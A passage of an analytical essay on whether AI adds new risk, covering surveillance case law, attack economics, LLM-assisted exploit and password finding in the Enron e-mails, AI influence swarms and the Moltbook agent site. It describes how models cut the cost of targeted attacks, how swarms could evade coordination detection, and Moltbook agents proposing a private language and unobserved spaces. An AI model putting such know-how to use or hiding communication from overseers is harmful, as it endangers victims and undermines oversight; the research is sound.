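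The rule has some odd results, though. Nearly all the cost of GPS tracking comes from attaching and removing the device, so it is much cheaper only for long jobs. On Bankston and Soltani's figures, GPS becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper after about 21 hours, so using the same device would be a search if the job lasted two days but not if it lasted an afternoon. If GPS is compared with a five-car tail instead, the threshold falls to about nine hours. They prefer to compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, which here means beepers. But then a technique could get three times cheaper, three times in a row, without ever breaking the rule, even though following someone would end up 27 times cheaper.

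### Nobody can say where the line is

In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), the law professor Orin Kerr made the main objection to the *Jones* concurrences. The "mosaic theory" is the idea that many observations can add up to a search even if none of them is a search by itself. Kerr thought courts should reject it because they would have no principled way to apply it. Judges would have to decide how many days are too many, which devices count, and which observations to add together. Alito had declined to draw an exact line, writing only that it "was surely crossed before the 4-week mark". Kerr also objected to relying on what people expect the police to be able to do, since hardly anybody knows what the police can do.

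This is a good objection to a legal test, because a police officer has to know beforehand whether she needs a warrant, and "surely less than four weeks" doesn't help her on day nine. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the amount matters. There are heaps of sand even though nobody can say how many grains make one. When a law needs an exact line, legislators often pick a number that could have been a little higher or lower, as they do with speed limits. Bankston and Soltani defend their factor of ten in a similar way. They admit that it is "somewhat arbitrary", but point out that it at least depends on prices, which a court can check, rather than on guesses.

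Kerr doesn't deny that the amount matters, either. Bankston and Soltani started from his theory of "equilibrium-adjustment", under which courts tighten the rules when technology gives the police much more power and loosen them when it helps criminals. They disagree with him about whether judges can turn this into a workable test.

In *Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court tried to avoid setting any threshold number of hours. The case began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to reveal whose phones were inside a given area at a given time. Google found 19 users within 150 metres in the hour around the robbery. The police narrowed these down in two steps and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, and by 2020 it was receiving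 more than 11,000 a year.

The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that the police had picked their two hours out of a database that recorded everything. She also argued that the line-drawing objection applied to the government's own position. If the first few hours did not count as a search, she asked, would the limit be two hours or six days, and could an officer ask for six hours, wait half an hour, and ask for six more?

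The Court held only that looking at the data was a search, however short the period. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Alito dissented. He still thought that a long record differs from a short one, and that two hours was plainly short. He agreed that limits on duration raise awkward questions, but said the majority's position did too. Bank records can reveal as much about a person as his phone does, he argued, yet under an older ruling the police can get them without a warrant. The same question arises for a list of Amazon purchases or a history of payments to friends.

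I think each side is right about the problem with the other's position. The majority no longer has to decide how many hours are too many, but it does have to decide which kinds of data are so revealing that the number of hours doesn't matter, which is again a question of degree.

### Cameras that read number plates

The dispute has since moved to number-plate cameras, which photograph passing cars, read the plates and store them in a database that police can search. Flock Safety is the largest American seller whose cameras have come before the courts. These cameras are a harder case than *Chatrie* because they capture only cars on public roads, which is also all the officers observed in *Knotts*, and each photograph records something any passer-by could have noticed.

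The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that no federal appeals court had yet decided whether searching such a database is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Most lower courts have said it isn't. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, in *United States v. Sturdivant*, called the question "close and difficult" but admitted the evidence. In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), two drivers sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its license plate cameras and lost. Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk's License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026) reports that the judge thought such cameras might violate the Fourth Amendment "someday", but that Norfolk's had not. The case is on appeal, and the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) urges reversal because of how much the technology can cover.

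Two federal judges then disagreed about Flock's license plate cameras in the autumn of 2026 (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). In October, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy who had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned a month of locations, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected her reasoning. He wrote that the cameras provide a snapshot of a car at one moment, and that he "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities". Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) similarly describes the company's pictures as separate observations at fixed places, not a continuous record.

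Judges find this difficult partly because the cameras so far produce a much thinner record than a phone does, but the network can cover a huge area. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, while the phone records in *Carpenter* gave a location 101 times a day on average, and Google's records in *Chatrie* typically did so 720 times a day. Sanders also describes a search in May 2025, in which the authorities in Texas checked 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. Whatever the reason for the search, no police force could have sent officers to 83,000 street corners to look for one car.

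Lewis's refusal to speculate is sensible for a judge deciding one defendant's case. It would be a mistake for a city deciding whether to buy the cameras, because the argument that there are too few to matter gets weaker with each new camera.

These rulings are about a constitutional right and don't measure harm, since a judge can find that the police carried out a search even if nobody suffered by it. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, mentions numerous reports of police officers using plate readers to stalk women, and says that more than 80 cities have cancelled their contracts or let them run out. An officer could always have stalked a woman by sitting outside her house, but it would have taken up his evenings, and she might have seen him. Tokson adds that defenders of the cameras cite studies in which they reduced car theft, so any count of what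 the cameras add has to include benefits as well as harms.

### Do computers raise new moral problems?

Philosophers have had this argument about computers in general. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor asked why computers should have their own branch of ethics when washing machines don't. He answered that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do any activity that can be described in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps. Computers therefore keep giving people new choices that no rules cover yet, and Moor called these gaps "policy vacuums". Often we can't fill the gap by applying an old rule, because it isn't clear which rule fits. Before a court can say who may copy a program, for example, somebody has to decide whether a program is more like a book or a machine.

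Moor also thought it mattered that people can't see what a computer is doing. He gave the example of a bank programmer who noticed that calculating interest leaves fractions of a cent after rounding, and had the computer pay these into his own account. A clerk with a pen could have done the same, but he would have had to alter thousands of entries by hand to make a few dollars, and somebody would probably have noticed.

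Deborah Johnson, whose textbook *Computer Ethics* came out the same year, thought less was new. She held that computers pose new versions of old moral problems, much as a newly discovered species can belong to a familiar genus. In her view, stealing by computer is still stealing, and the questions about privacy and power are old ones. But she also thought that computers could make the old problems worse, and that people would have to work out how ordinary moral rules apply to unfamiliar situations.

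In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), Walter Maner argued that some moral problems could not have existed without computers. He considered a problem unique if there was no convincing comparison that didn't involve a computer. He listed properties of computers that he thought produced such problems, including that they are uniquely complex, fast and cheap, and that they make perfect copies.

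Maner's test has the same weakness as "a cron job could do that", in reverse. People who want a comparison can nearly always find one by stretching it. The bank clerk with the pen is a fair comparison for judging what kind of wrong the programmer did, but not for judging how much a dishonest employee can steal. Speed and cheapness are also odd entries on a list of unique properties, since a fast, cheap computer differs from a slow, expensive one only in degree.

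Herman Tavani pointed out in *The Uniqueness Debate in Computer Ethics* (2002) that a technology can have unique features without raising any unique moral problem, so Maner's side of the dispute needs further argument to show that the problems are unique too. He also denied that much depends on whether they are, since computer ethics can be worth studying even if every problem in it is a version of an old one.

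A familiar risk can become much worse without changing in kind. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and people still expect governments to worry about them even though cars have been around for so long. If a change in the law doubled the number of deaths, it would be a disaster even if the accidents were of the same kind as before.

Novelty matters because it affects what we should do. There may already be laws against an old harm and people who know how to deal with it. A bank robbed by computer, for example, can still call the police. But an old remedy may depend on the harm being rare. If a court that can hear 20 fraud cases a year receives 2,000, most of the victims will wait a very long time, even though the legal problem is not new.

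### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

"Faster, cheaper or more often" covers several different changes. *Where AI Provides Value*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's weblog *Schneier on Security*, lists four advantages an AI system can have over people even if it does the job less well. Speed is how quickly it finishes one task, and scale is how many tasks it can do at once. Scope is how many kinds of task it can handle, and sophistication is how many factors it can consider in a single decision.

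A later essay, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, applies the list to attacks on computers and adds that an AI agent needs to excel in only one of the four to be useful. So it is little comfort that a human expert would do better, since one expert could not, for example, write a million letters by tomorrow, even mediocre ones.

License plate cameras show the first three fairly clearly. A search takes moments and can cover 83,000 cameras, and an officer can use the same database to find a stolen car, a missing woman or a former girlfriend.

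The list also helps show when "people could already do that" is true. You can usually get more scale by hiring more people, and more scope by hiring people with different skills. Posner's ten million officers are an example. Hiring helps less with speed, because a thousand clerks can get through a pile of forms a thousand times faster than one clerk, but they can't answer a single question in a thousandth of a second. Extra people may not add any sophistication at all, as when a hundred weak chess players work together and still lose to a grandmaster.

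So when a system's advantage is in scale or scope, people will usually be right to say that it does nothing new. These are also the cases in which that tells us least about the harm, since what kept the harm small was that nobody could afford to hire all those people. (How far the cost of each target has to fall before an attacker bothers is a separate matter.)

### New in kind and added in amount

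"There is nothing new about this" can mean that the system does nothing new in kind, or that it adds nothing to what already happens. People tend to give evidence for the first claim and conclude the second. The fact that police could always follow a car is evidence that GPS tracking isn't new in kind, but not evidence about how many cars they will now follow.

Whether a technology does something new in kind doesn't determine how much risk it adds. The beeper in *Knotts* did nothing new in kind and, at 2.6 times cheaper than five cars, probably didn't add much risk, so the objection was reasonable there. GPS did nothing new in kind either, but it let the FBI follow more people than it had agents to follow. A stranger on another continent can now break into a badly protected light bulb and make it flicker, which was never possible with a candle. That ability is new in kind, but it adds next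 to no risk for most households.

Even if De Seversky was right about his 200 bombers, he could have been wrong to call the alarm hysteria. To show that the bomb added little, he would have needed to estimate how many cities an enemy could destroy in a week with atomic bombs and how many without them. People alarmed by the bomb needed the same two estimates to justify their alarm.

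## Scale: the cost of reaching each target

How many people a tool can harm depends largely on how much time, money or effort it takes to reach each additional person. A burglar who can open any lock in five minutes can still rob only a few houses a night. Someone with a printing press can deliver leaflets to every house in town, but can't use them to break in.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used this difference to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to become victims of online crime each year. Close to two billion people were online, many without even basic precautions. Herley thought the reason was the cost of attacks. He called an attack *scalable* if its cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, and *non-scalable* if it takes effort for each person.

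Bulk phishing is scalable. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk, points out that once the equipment is in place, ten million phishing e-mails cost hardly more than five million. Spear phishing isn't scalable, because somebody has to study each victim. In an invented example, a bulk mailing costs $1,000 to set up and a hundredth of a cent per message, while a spear phisher spends $50 worth of time researching each victim.

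| Targets | Bulk mailing | Researched e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,100 | $50,000,000 |

Sending a researched e-mail is the better way to cheat one person, but it's hopeless against a million people, even though the millionth e-mail is no harder to write than the first. So we can learn very little from a demonstration on one victim about what the same method could do to a country.

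Herley concluded that attackers who put effort into each victim have to pick people who are worth much more than average. He noted that wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. The rest are mostly a waste of such an attacker's time, however careless they are with their passwords.

### Finding victims and getting paid

Attackers also have to find people who are profitable to attack. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 is profitable, and that the attacker breaks even if one attack in twenty succeeds. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everybody else.

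Herley compares this with medical tests, which doctors have had decades to improve. A mammogram flags about 94% of women with cancer and 6.5% of women without it, so a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer. An attacker with an equally good test for profitable victims would pick out about 690 unprofitable people for every profitable one, when he can afford only nineteen. Two billion internet users would include 200,000 profitable victims, but he couldn't identify them accurately enough to make a profit.

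The attacker then has to turn the attack into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who accept a stolen transfer and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule can handle one or two transfers before they start to bounce. Herley therefore thinks that the limit on this business is recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords. This is a real case of the bottleneck in the invented fraud example.

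He also argues that automated attacks are not free. If they were, criminals would attack everybody all the time, and there would be more spam than there is.

### 350 million e-mails and 28 sales

Spam is almost free to send, and criminals automated it long before language models. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how few successes it needs. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites. The copy of an online pharmacy accepted no payments, so the researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

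Over 26 days, the pharmacy campaign targeted 347,590,389 addresses. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of the messages. The website had 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors went on to the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million addresses targeted.

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. Advertisers pay at least 25 cents a letter for ordinary post, so sending each message as a letter would have cost about $87 million. Hiring a spam service, at the usual price of just under $80 per million messages, would have cost about ten times what the campaign earned. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. The researchers had seen only about 1.5% of the network, and estimated that the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day. They also warned against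 applying their success rate to other kinds of spam.

For spam like this, the cron-job objection is right. A crude script can already send hundreds of millions of messages, and doing so is profitable even when almost everybody ignores them. Using a language model could easily make it less profitable. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one tailored e-mail at between $0.002 and $0.004, which is 250 to 500 times what Storm earned per message. At about $100 a sale, a spammer would need one buyer in every 25,000 to 50,000 recipients just to cover that cost.

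Tailoring a message is profitable only if it makes people far more likely to respond, or if each victim loses much more than $100. Spear phishing may well meet both conditions. Storm's spam would have been useless for cheating one particular person, since the chance that a given recipient would buy was about one in twelve million.

### Breadth or depth

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar accounting to people who break into computers for money. LLMs are large language models, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw in a program to get in. Their model of what an attack is worth to the attacker is deliberately simple:

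value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

They argue that attackers have had to choose between breadth and depth. An attacker who wants breadth does the same thing to everybody. With ransomware, for example, the attacker locks victims' files and demands money to unlock them, which works because nearly everyone wants their files back. An attacker who wants depth spends a long time on one valuable target, such as a bank. Most people probably have something on their computers that they would pay more to protect than they would to get their files back, but somebody would have to read everything to find it.

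A hypothetical example shows why attackers don't read each victim's files. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 to prepare and reaches 10,000 people, who pay $50 each on average. The attacker makes $400,000. If he knew each victim's secrets, he could get $200 from each, but paying an accomplice to read the files would cost $300 per victim. He would lose $100 on every victim, or $1.1 million in total including preparation. If a language model could read the files for $5 per victim, he would make $195 on each, or $1.85 million in total after preparation.

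Using the model is therefore profitable if it costs less than the additional money its reading brings in, even if it reads no better than the accomplice. Replacing the accomplice with the model is the same kind of change as replacing five cars with a GPS device, except that the expensive part was reading instead of driving.

An attacker also has to prepare, and may need weeks to understand a program and find a flaw in it, however many people use it. Carlini and colleagues point out that a program with 10,000 users is probably much easier to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers concentrate on popular software. Programs with few users have been fairly safe, even though many are badly made, because attacking them wasn't worth the trouble.

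To see whether a model could change this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, rating three as high-severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each high-severity flaw, not counting the time spent on checking. The researchers thought this was still too expensive for criminals. Only one developer replied when they reported the flaws, so cheaper searches may not lead to many repairs.

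Their argument is about criminals who want money and are short of staff. They did not expect the models of May 2025 to help government hackers much, since a government can already pay experts to spend months on one target. An intelligence agency could already read your e-mail, so a cheaper way to read it changes little for the people the agency already cares about, but it could change a lot for people whose e-mail nobody has thought worth reading.

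Carlini and colleagues don't think language models' mistakes protect anyone. If 10% of attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument about AI agents, adding that attacks with low success rates remain profitable as models get cheaper to run.

This is convincing for an attacker who loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Herley's article raises some doubt by noting that attacks on millions of people are hard to hide. They alert defenders and attract other criminals who compete for the same victims. A failed attempt can also show a security company what to block, though tailored attacks may be harder to recognise than a million identical ones.

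### A $1.50 scanner against a $60 model

Carlini and colleagues also compared a language model directly with a simple existing tool, which people who make the cron-job objection rarely do. The task was to find passwords in about half a million e-mails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. The simple tool was a Google scanner of the kind companies use to find sensitive data in their own files.

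| | Conventional scanner | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of searching all the e-mails | $1.50 | roughly $60 to $100 |
| Passwords found | slightly more than 300 | more than 600 |
| Precision | just under 70% | over 95% |

Precision is the share of reported passwords that are real. The model found twice as many passwords as the scanner and left fewer false alarms to sort through, about thirty compared with around a hundred.

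The break-even value of a password is the additional cost of using the model divided by the number of additional passwords. If a thief can sell a password for more than that, the model is the better choice, and otherwise the scanner is. With the rounded figures in the table, the break-even value is between $0.20 and $0.33. Carlini and colleagues put it at $0.40 for passwords and $4.48 for credit card numbers.

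They assumed that sorting out the false alarms costs nothing, which favours the scanner because it raises more of them. They also warn that the figures probably don't apply to modern e-mail, because people send passwords by e-mail much less often than they did around 2002.

The calculation is also based on a thief who has only one collection of e-mails. If he had plenty of them, he could spend his $60 running the scanner over forty collections of the same size and find about 12,000 passwords, twenty times as many as the model finds in one. The scanner would then be the better choice even if each password were worth $10. The model makes sense when stolen e-mail is scarce and the thief wants to get everything he can out of it. In that case, someone who says that a scanner could do the job may be wrong, though they would be right about a thief with plenty of e-mail.

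The comparison changed again when the researchers translated a sample of the e-mails into other languages. The scanner did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found just 21. The language model's count varied by no more than 6% across languages. An engineer could presumably improve the scanner's rules for Bengali, but somebody would have to do the same for every other language and for every country's equivalent of a social security number.

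Some searches had no scanner to compare with. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's e-mails in turn and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. The model could combine hints from many messages, so no single message had to mention the affair. A blackmailer could always have paid someone to read the man's e-mail, but would first have needed a reason to pick him out of 150 employees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

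### What happens when the price falls

These prices are from spring 2025 and have been falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level exam in physics, chemistry and biology cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

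If the price falls 13-fold a year, it falls by a factor of about 47 in eighteen months. The $60 search of the Enron e-mails would then cost about $1.30, less than the scanner costs. If the search for secrets like the affair cost $3,000 to begin with, it would then cost about $64, or 43 cents per employee.

This is only an illustration, since Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching test scores, not of finding passwords. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five tests in mathematics, science and games. The rate at which prices fall also depends on how long models have been able to do the task. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The cheap models in the Enron comparison did not reach a new level of performance even at the time, so the slower rate may fit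 them better. It would bring the $60 down to about $5.90. The model would still cost four times as much as the scanner, but each additional password would cost only about a cent and a half.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.23 a year on another.

Even the slowest of these rates would eventually make the model cheap enough for most purposes, so anyone who argues that criminals will stick to simple tools because they are cheaper has to recheck prices every few months. The argument from bottlenecks lasts longer, because a thief who can't find enough mules gains little from a cheaper way to read e-mail, and the price of language models has no direct effect on how many people will lend him their bank accounts. Falling prices also help companies find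 and remove passwords in their own files before anyone steals them.

### Estimates of the total effect

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much risk AI adds when all of this is combined, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they calculated the expected harm in a year, estimating the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately. They did this first for a baseline with little or no use of AI, and then for attackers with unrestricted access to the best models of October 2025.

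Murray and colleagues got most of their estimates of what AI adds by asking a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

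The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped considerably with researching people and writing them personalized messages. The estimates were even higher when the researchers assumed a stronger AI that could do every task in the two hacking tests they used.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. But part of the fall seems to come from the method, because the baseline estimates included rare, enormous losses that the simulated experts often left out when they estimated the effect of AI. If an attack usually does $1 million of damage but occasionally does $50 million, leaving out the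 occasional case lowers the average even though the attack is no less dangerous. The two results are a reason to doubt that AI was helping these attackers much in 2025, but only a weak reason to think it was hindering them.

Depending on the scenario, the main reason for a change in risk was the number of attackers, their chance of success or the damage they did. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, which counts against the view that AI will do harm mainly by letting each criminal attack more often. The simulated experts thought that criminals would limit their attacks because more attacks meant a greater chance of getting caught, and because they lacked the infrastructure.

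For ransomware, the estimated effect of AI clearly depended on the size of the victim. The estimates showed more attackers going after small companies and many more successful attacks on them. The number going after large companies hardly changed, and their successes rose only modestly. A large company was already worth weeks of a skilled criminal's time, even without AI.

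## Coordination: separate scripts and agents that respond to each other

A thousand copies of a script do a thousand times as much work as one, but no copy reacts to what the others do. Suppose a restaurant owner uses a script to post "Great food, friendly staff!" from a thousand fake accounts. When a real customer writes that the fish made him ill, the accounts go on praising the staff. If the owner had hired a thousand people instead, one would say that she had the fish that night and felt fine, another would ask what else he had eaten, and most would keep quiet to avoid suspicion.

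Scripts can coordinate up to a point. Ten cron jobs can share a list of tasks, and each can mark a task as taken before starting it, so that no two do the same work. Programmers have written software like this for decades. But the programmer has to decide beforehand what messages the scripts will exchange and how each will respond. The restaurant owner could add a rule for complaints about fish, but that rule wouldn't cover a complaint about a mouse.

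The cron-job objection is sound when a group only has to divide up a known task, but much weaker when the members have to react to things nobody foresaw, because the scripts then need a language model to read and answer what people write.

Varied wording also makes a group harder to stop. A moderator who finds one of 1,000 identical reviews can find and delete the rest with a single search. If every review is different and takes ten minutes to judge, checking them all takes about 167 hours.

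### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keep lasting identities and memories,
2. coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
3. adapt in real time to the platform and to how people respond,
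4. need little human supervision, and
5. can work across several platforms.

They contrast this with older campaigns, which made a message look popular through "repetition, manual scheduling, and rigid scripts". A cron job could run much of a campaign like that. In a swarm, one person might operate thousands of invented personas, each adapting to its own surroundings and occasionally checking in with a central computer. Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be a coincidence, so a swarm that varied its posts and timing could escape detection.

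Much of this is a forecast. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) points out that the designers of simulations usually specify the coordination in advance, so simulations don't settle whether agents would coordinate on their own.

A paper from October 2026 is stricter about the word. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, examine what swarms could do in African countries, with Mali and Ethiopia as their main cases. They say that a large volume of AI-generated propaganda is not in itself a swarm, and neither is a set of fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule. Size isn't the defining feature. They grade campaigns on four levels:

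| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted content production | People run the campaign and use AI to write, translate or vary messages |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Many accounts with different identities spread a common message, mostly under human direction |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Agents change their messages and targets according to the response, with less supervision |
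| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves |

They consider goal-revising swarms speculative, and found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect to see a mixture first, in which people supply the judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts while AI supplies the quantity. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility. That campaign used AI to help produce content, which required no coordination between agents.

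### The Russian campaign of 2016

Even a well-staffed campaign may achieve little. Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, ran fake accounts on Twitter. According to research cited by Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so these results don't prove that it failed completely. But they use the case to illustrate the limits of running campaigns by hand, which costs a lot and makes both posting and learning from mistakes slow. They think AI could remove those limits.

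That depends on why the campaign failed. If it failed because its staff could not tailor enough messages to enough people, a swarm could do much better. If it failed because posts by strangers rarely change anyone's vote, a swarm would face the same limit. We can't tell from the 2016 figures which explanation is right, but they are evidence against assuming that a campaign is dangerous because it is coordinated, since this one was coordinated and had paid staff. Influence that continues for years is a separate question.

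### Moltbook and its timer

Moltbook was the first chance to watch a very large number of agents interact in public. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht bought a Mac mini in January 2026, installed OpenClaw on it, and told his agent he wanted a site like Reddit where only agents could post. Five days after he began, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, which had posted more than 124,000 times.

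Agents came back to the site because of the heartbeat, a timer that woke them regularly. *Cron vs Heartbeat*, a guide from when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, recommends cron for jobs that must run at an exact time, such as a report at nine sharp, and the heartbeat for jobs whose timing can drift a little, such as checking an inbox. The agent woke with its recent conversations still in memory and messaged its owner only if something needed attention.

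*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the instructions that added Moltbook to the heartbeat checklist and set a minimum of four hours between visits. The model still determined whether to post and what to write when the timer prompted an agent to look at the site.

Agents wrote about being conscious, announced a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity, and proposed a private language that people could not read.

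Sceptics questioned how new and how autonomous the agents were. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 called agents "hardly a new or breathtaking kind of technology", since they are language models with access to more parts of a computer. *On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article that called the site "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set up the agents and told them how to behave. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Wiz also found the site had no way to distinguish an AI agent from "just a human with a script".

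### Karpathy's reply

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. He also shared a post calling for spaces where agents could talk unobserved. According to Business Today (2026), *MIT Technology Review* later found that a human pretending to be a bot had written that post.

When people accused Karpathy of overhyping the site, he called it a dumpster fire, full of spam, scams and posts that people had prompted on purpose, and agreed that language models had talked to each other in a loop before. But nobody had seen so many of them, 150,000 at the time, connected through one lasting shared scratchpad. Each had its own data, tools and instructions, and he thought it very hard to predict what a network of them would do. One possibility he listed was text that spread from agent to agent like a virus. He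 also thought that much of the disagreement arose because some people judged the current state of things and others judged how fast it was changing.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument in *Into the mist*. He wrote that earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, and that a scratchpad all agents can read and write to might make large-scale coordination possible.

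Karpathy's figure of 150,000 agents overstates the activity on the site. Far fewer people were involved, and over the site's first two weeks only 55,932 accounts posted or commented. Fewer than 10,000 posted five times or more.

His point about slopes is a good reply to anyone who infers from a silly website in January that agent networks will always be silly. But estimating a slope takes at least two measurements. The number of agents was rising fast, which is little evidence of whether they were getting better at working together, and finding that out required measuring how they behaved.

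### Were the posts on a timer?

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tested whether posts followed the heartbeat, using 226,938 posts collected from the first two weeks. Li reasoned that an agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, whereas a person could tell an agent to post at any time.

Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

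The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their average. Suppose one agent posts five times, with gaps of 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and every gap is one hour away from it, so the standard deviation is 1 hour and the CoV is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

A second agent also posts five times, with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The average gap is again 4 hours. The squared distances from that average are 9, 9, 9 and 81, which average 27. The square root of 27 is about 5.2, so the CoV is 5.2 ÷ 4 = 1.3. Both agents posted equally often, but the second looks as if its owner played with it for an evening and came back the next morning.

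Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Li included only accounts with at least five posts, which left 9,838.

| CoV | Timing | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

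So 15.3% of these accounts looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

Very regular posting is a sign of a bot on most social networks, but on Moltbook, where every account was supposed to be a bot, it became evidence that no human was interfering. A timer doesn't explain a post that a person told an agent to make, which is a problem for sceptics who said both that Moltbook was only models on a timer and that people were directing the agents. By Li's figures, the timer accounts were a minority even if all the mixed accounts are included.

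The test also can't distinguish an agent from a cron job. A script that posted the same sentence every four hours would have a CoV close to zero, so Li's method would rank it among the most autonomous accounts on the site.

### The 44-hour shutdown

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous, but could use an outage to check the classification. At the end of January, Moltbook went offline after Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. When the site returned on February 3, it had cancelled the keys that agents used to log in, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

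If the timing measure picks up human involvement, Li reasoned, the two kinds of account should return at different times. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall, although the share elsewhere in the paper is 54.8%. The difference is large either way. (Li puts the shutdown at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.)

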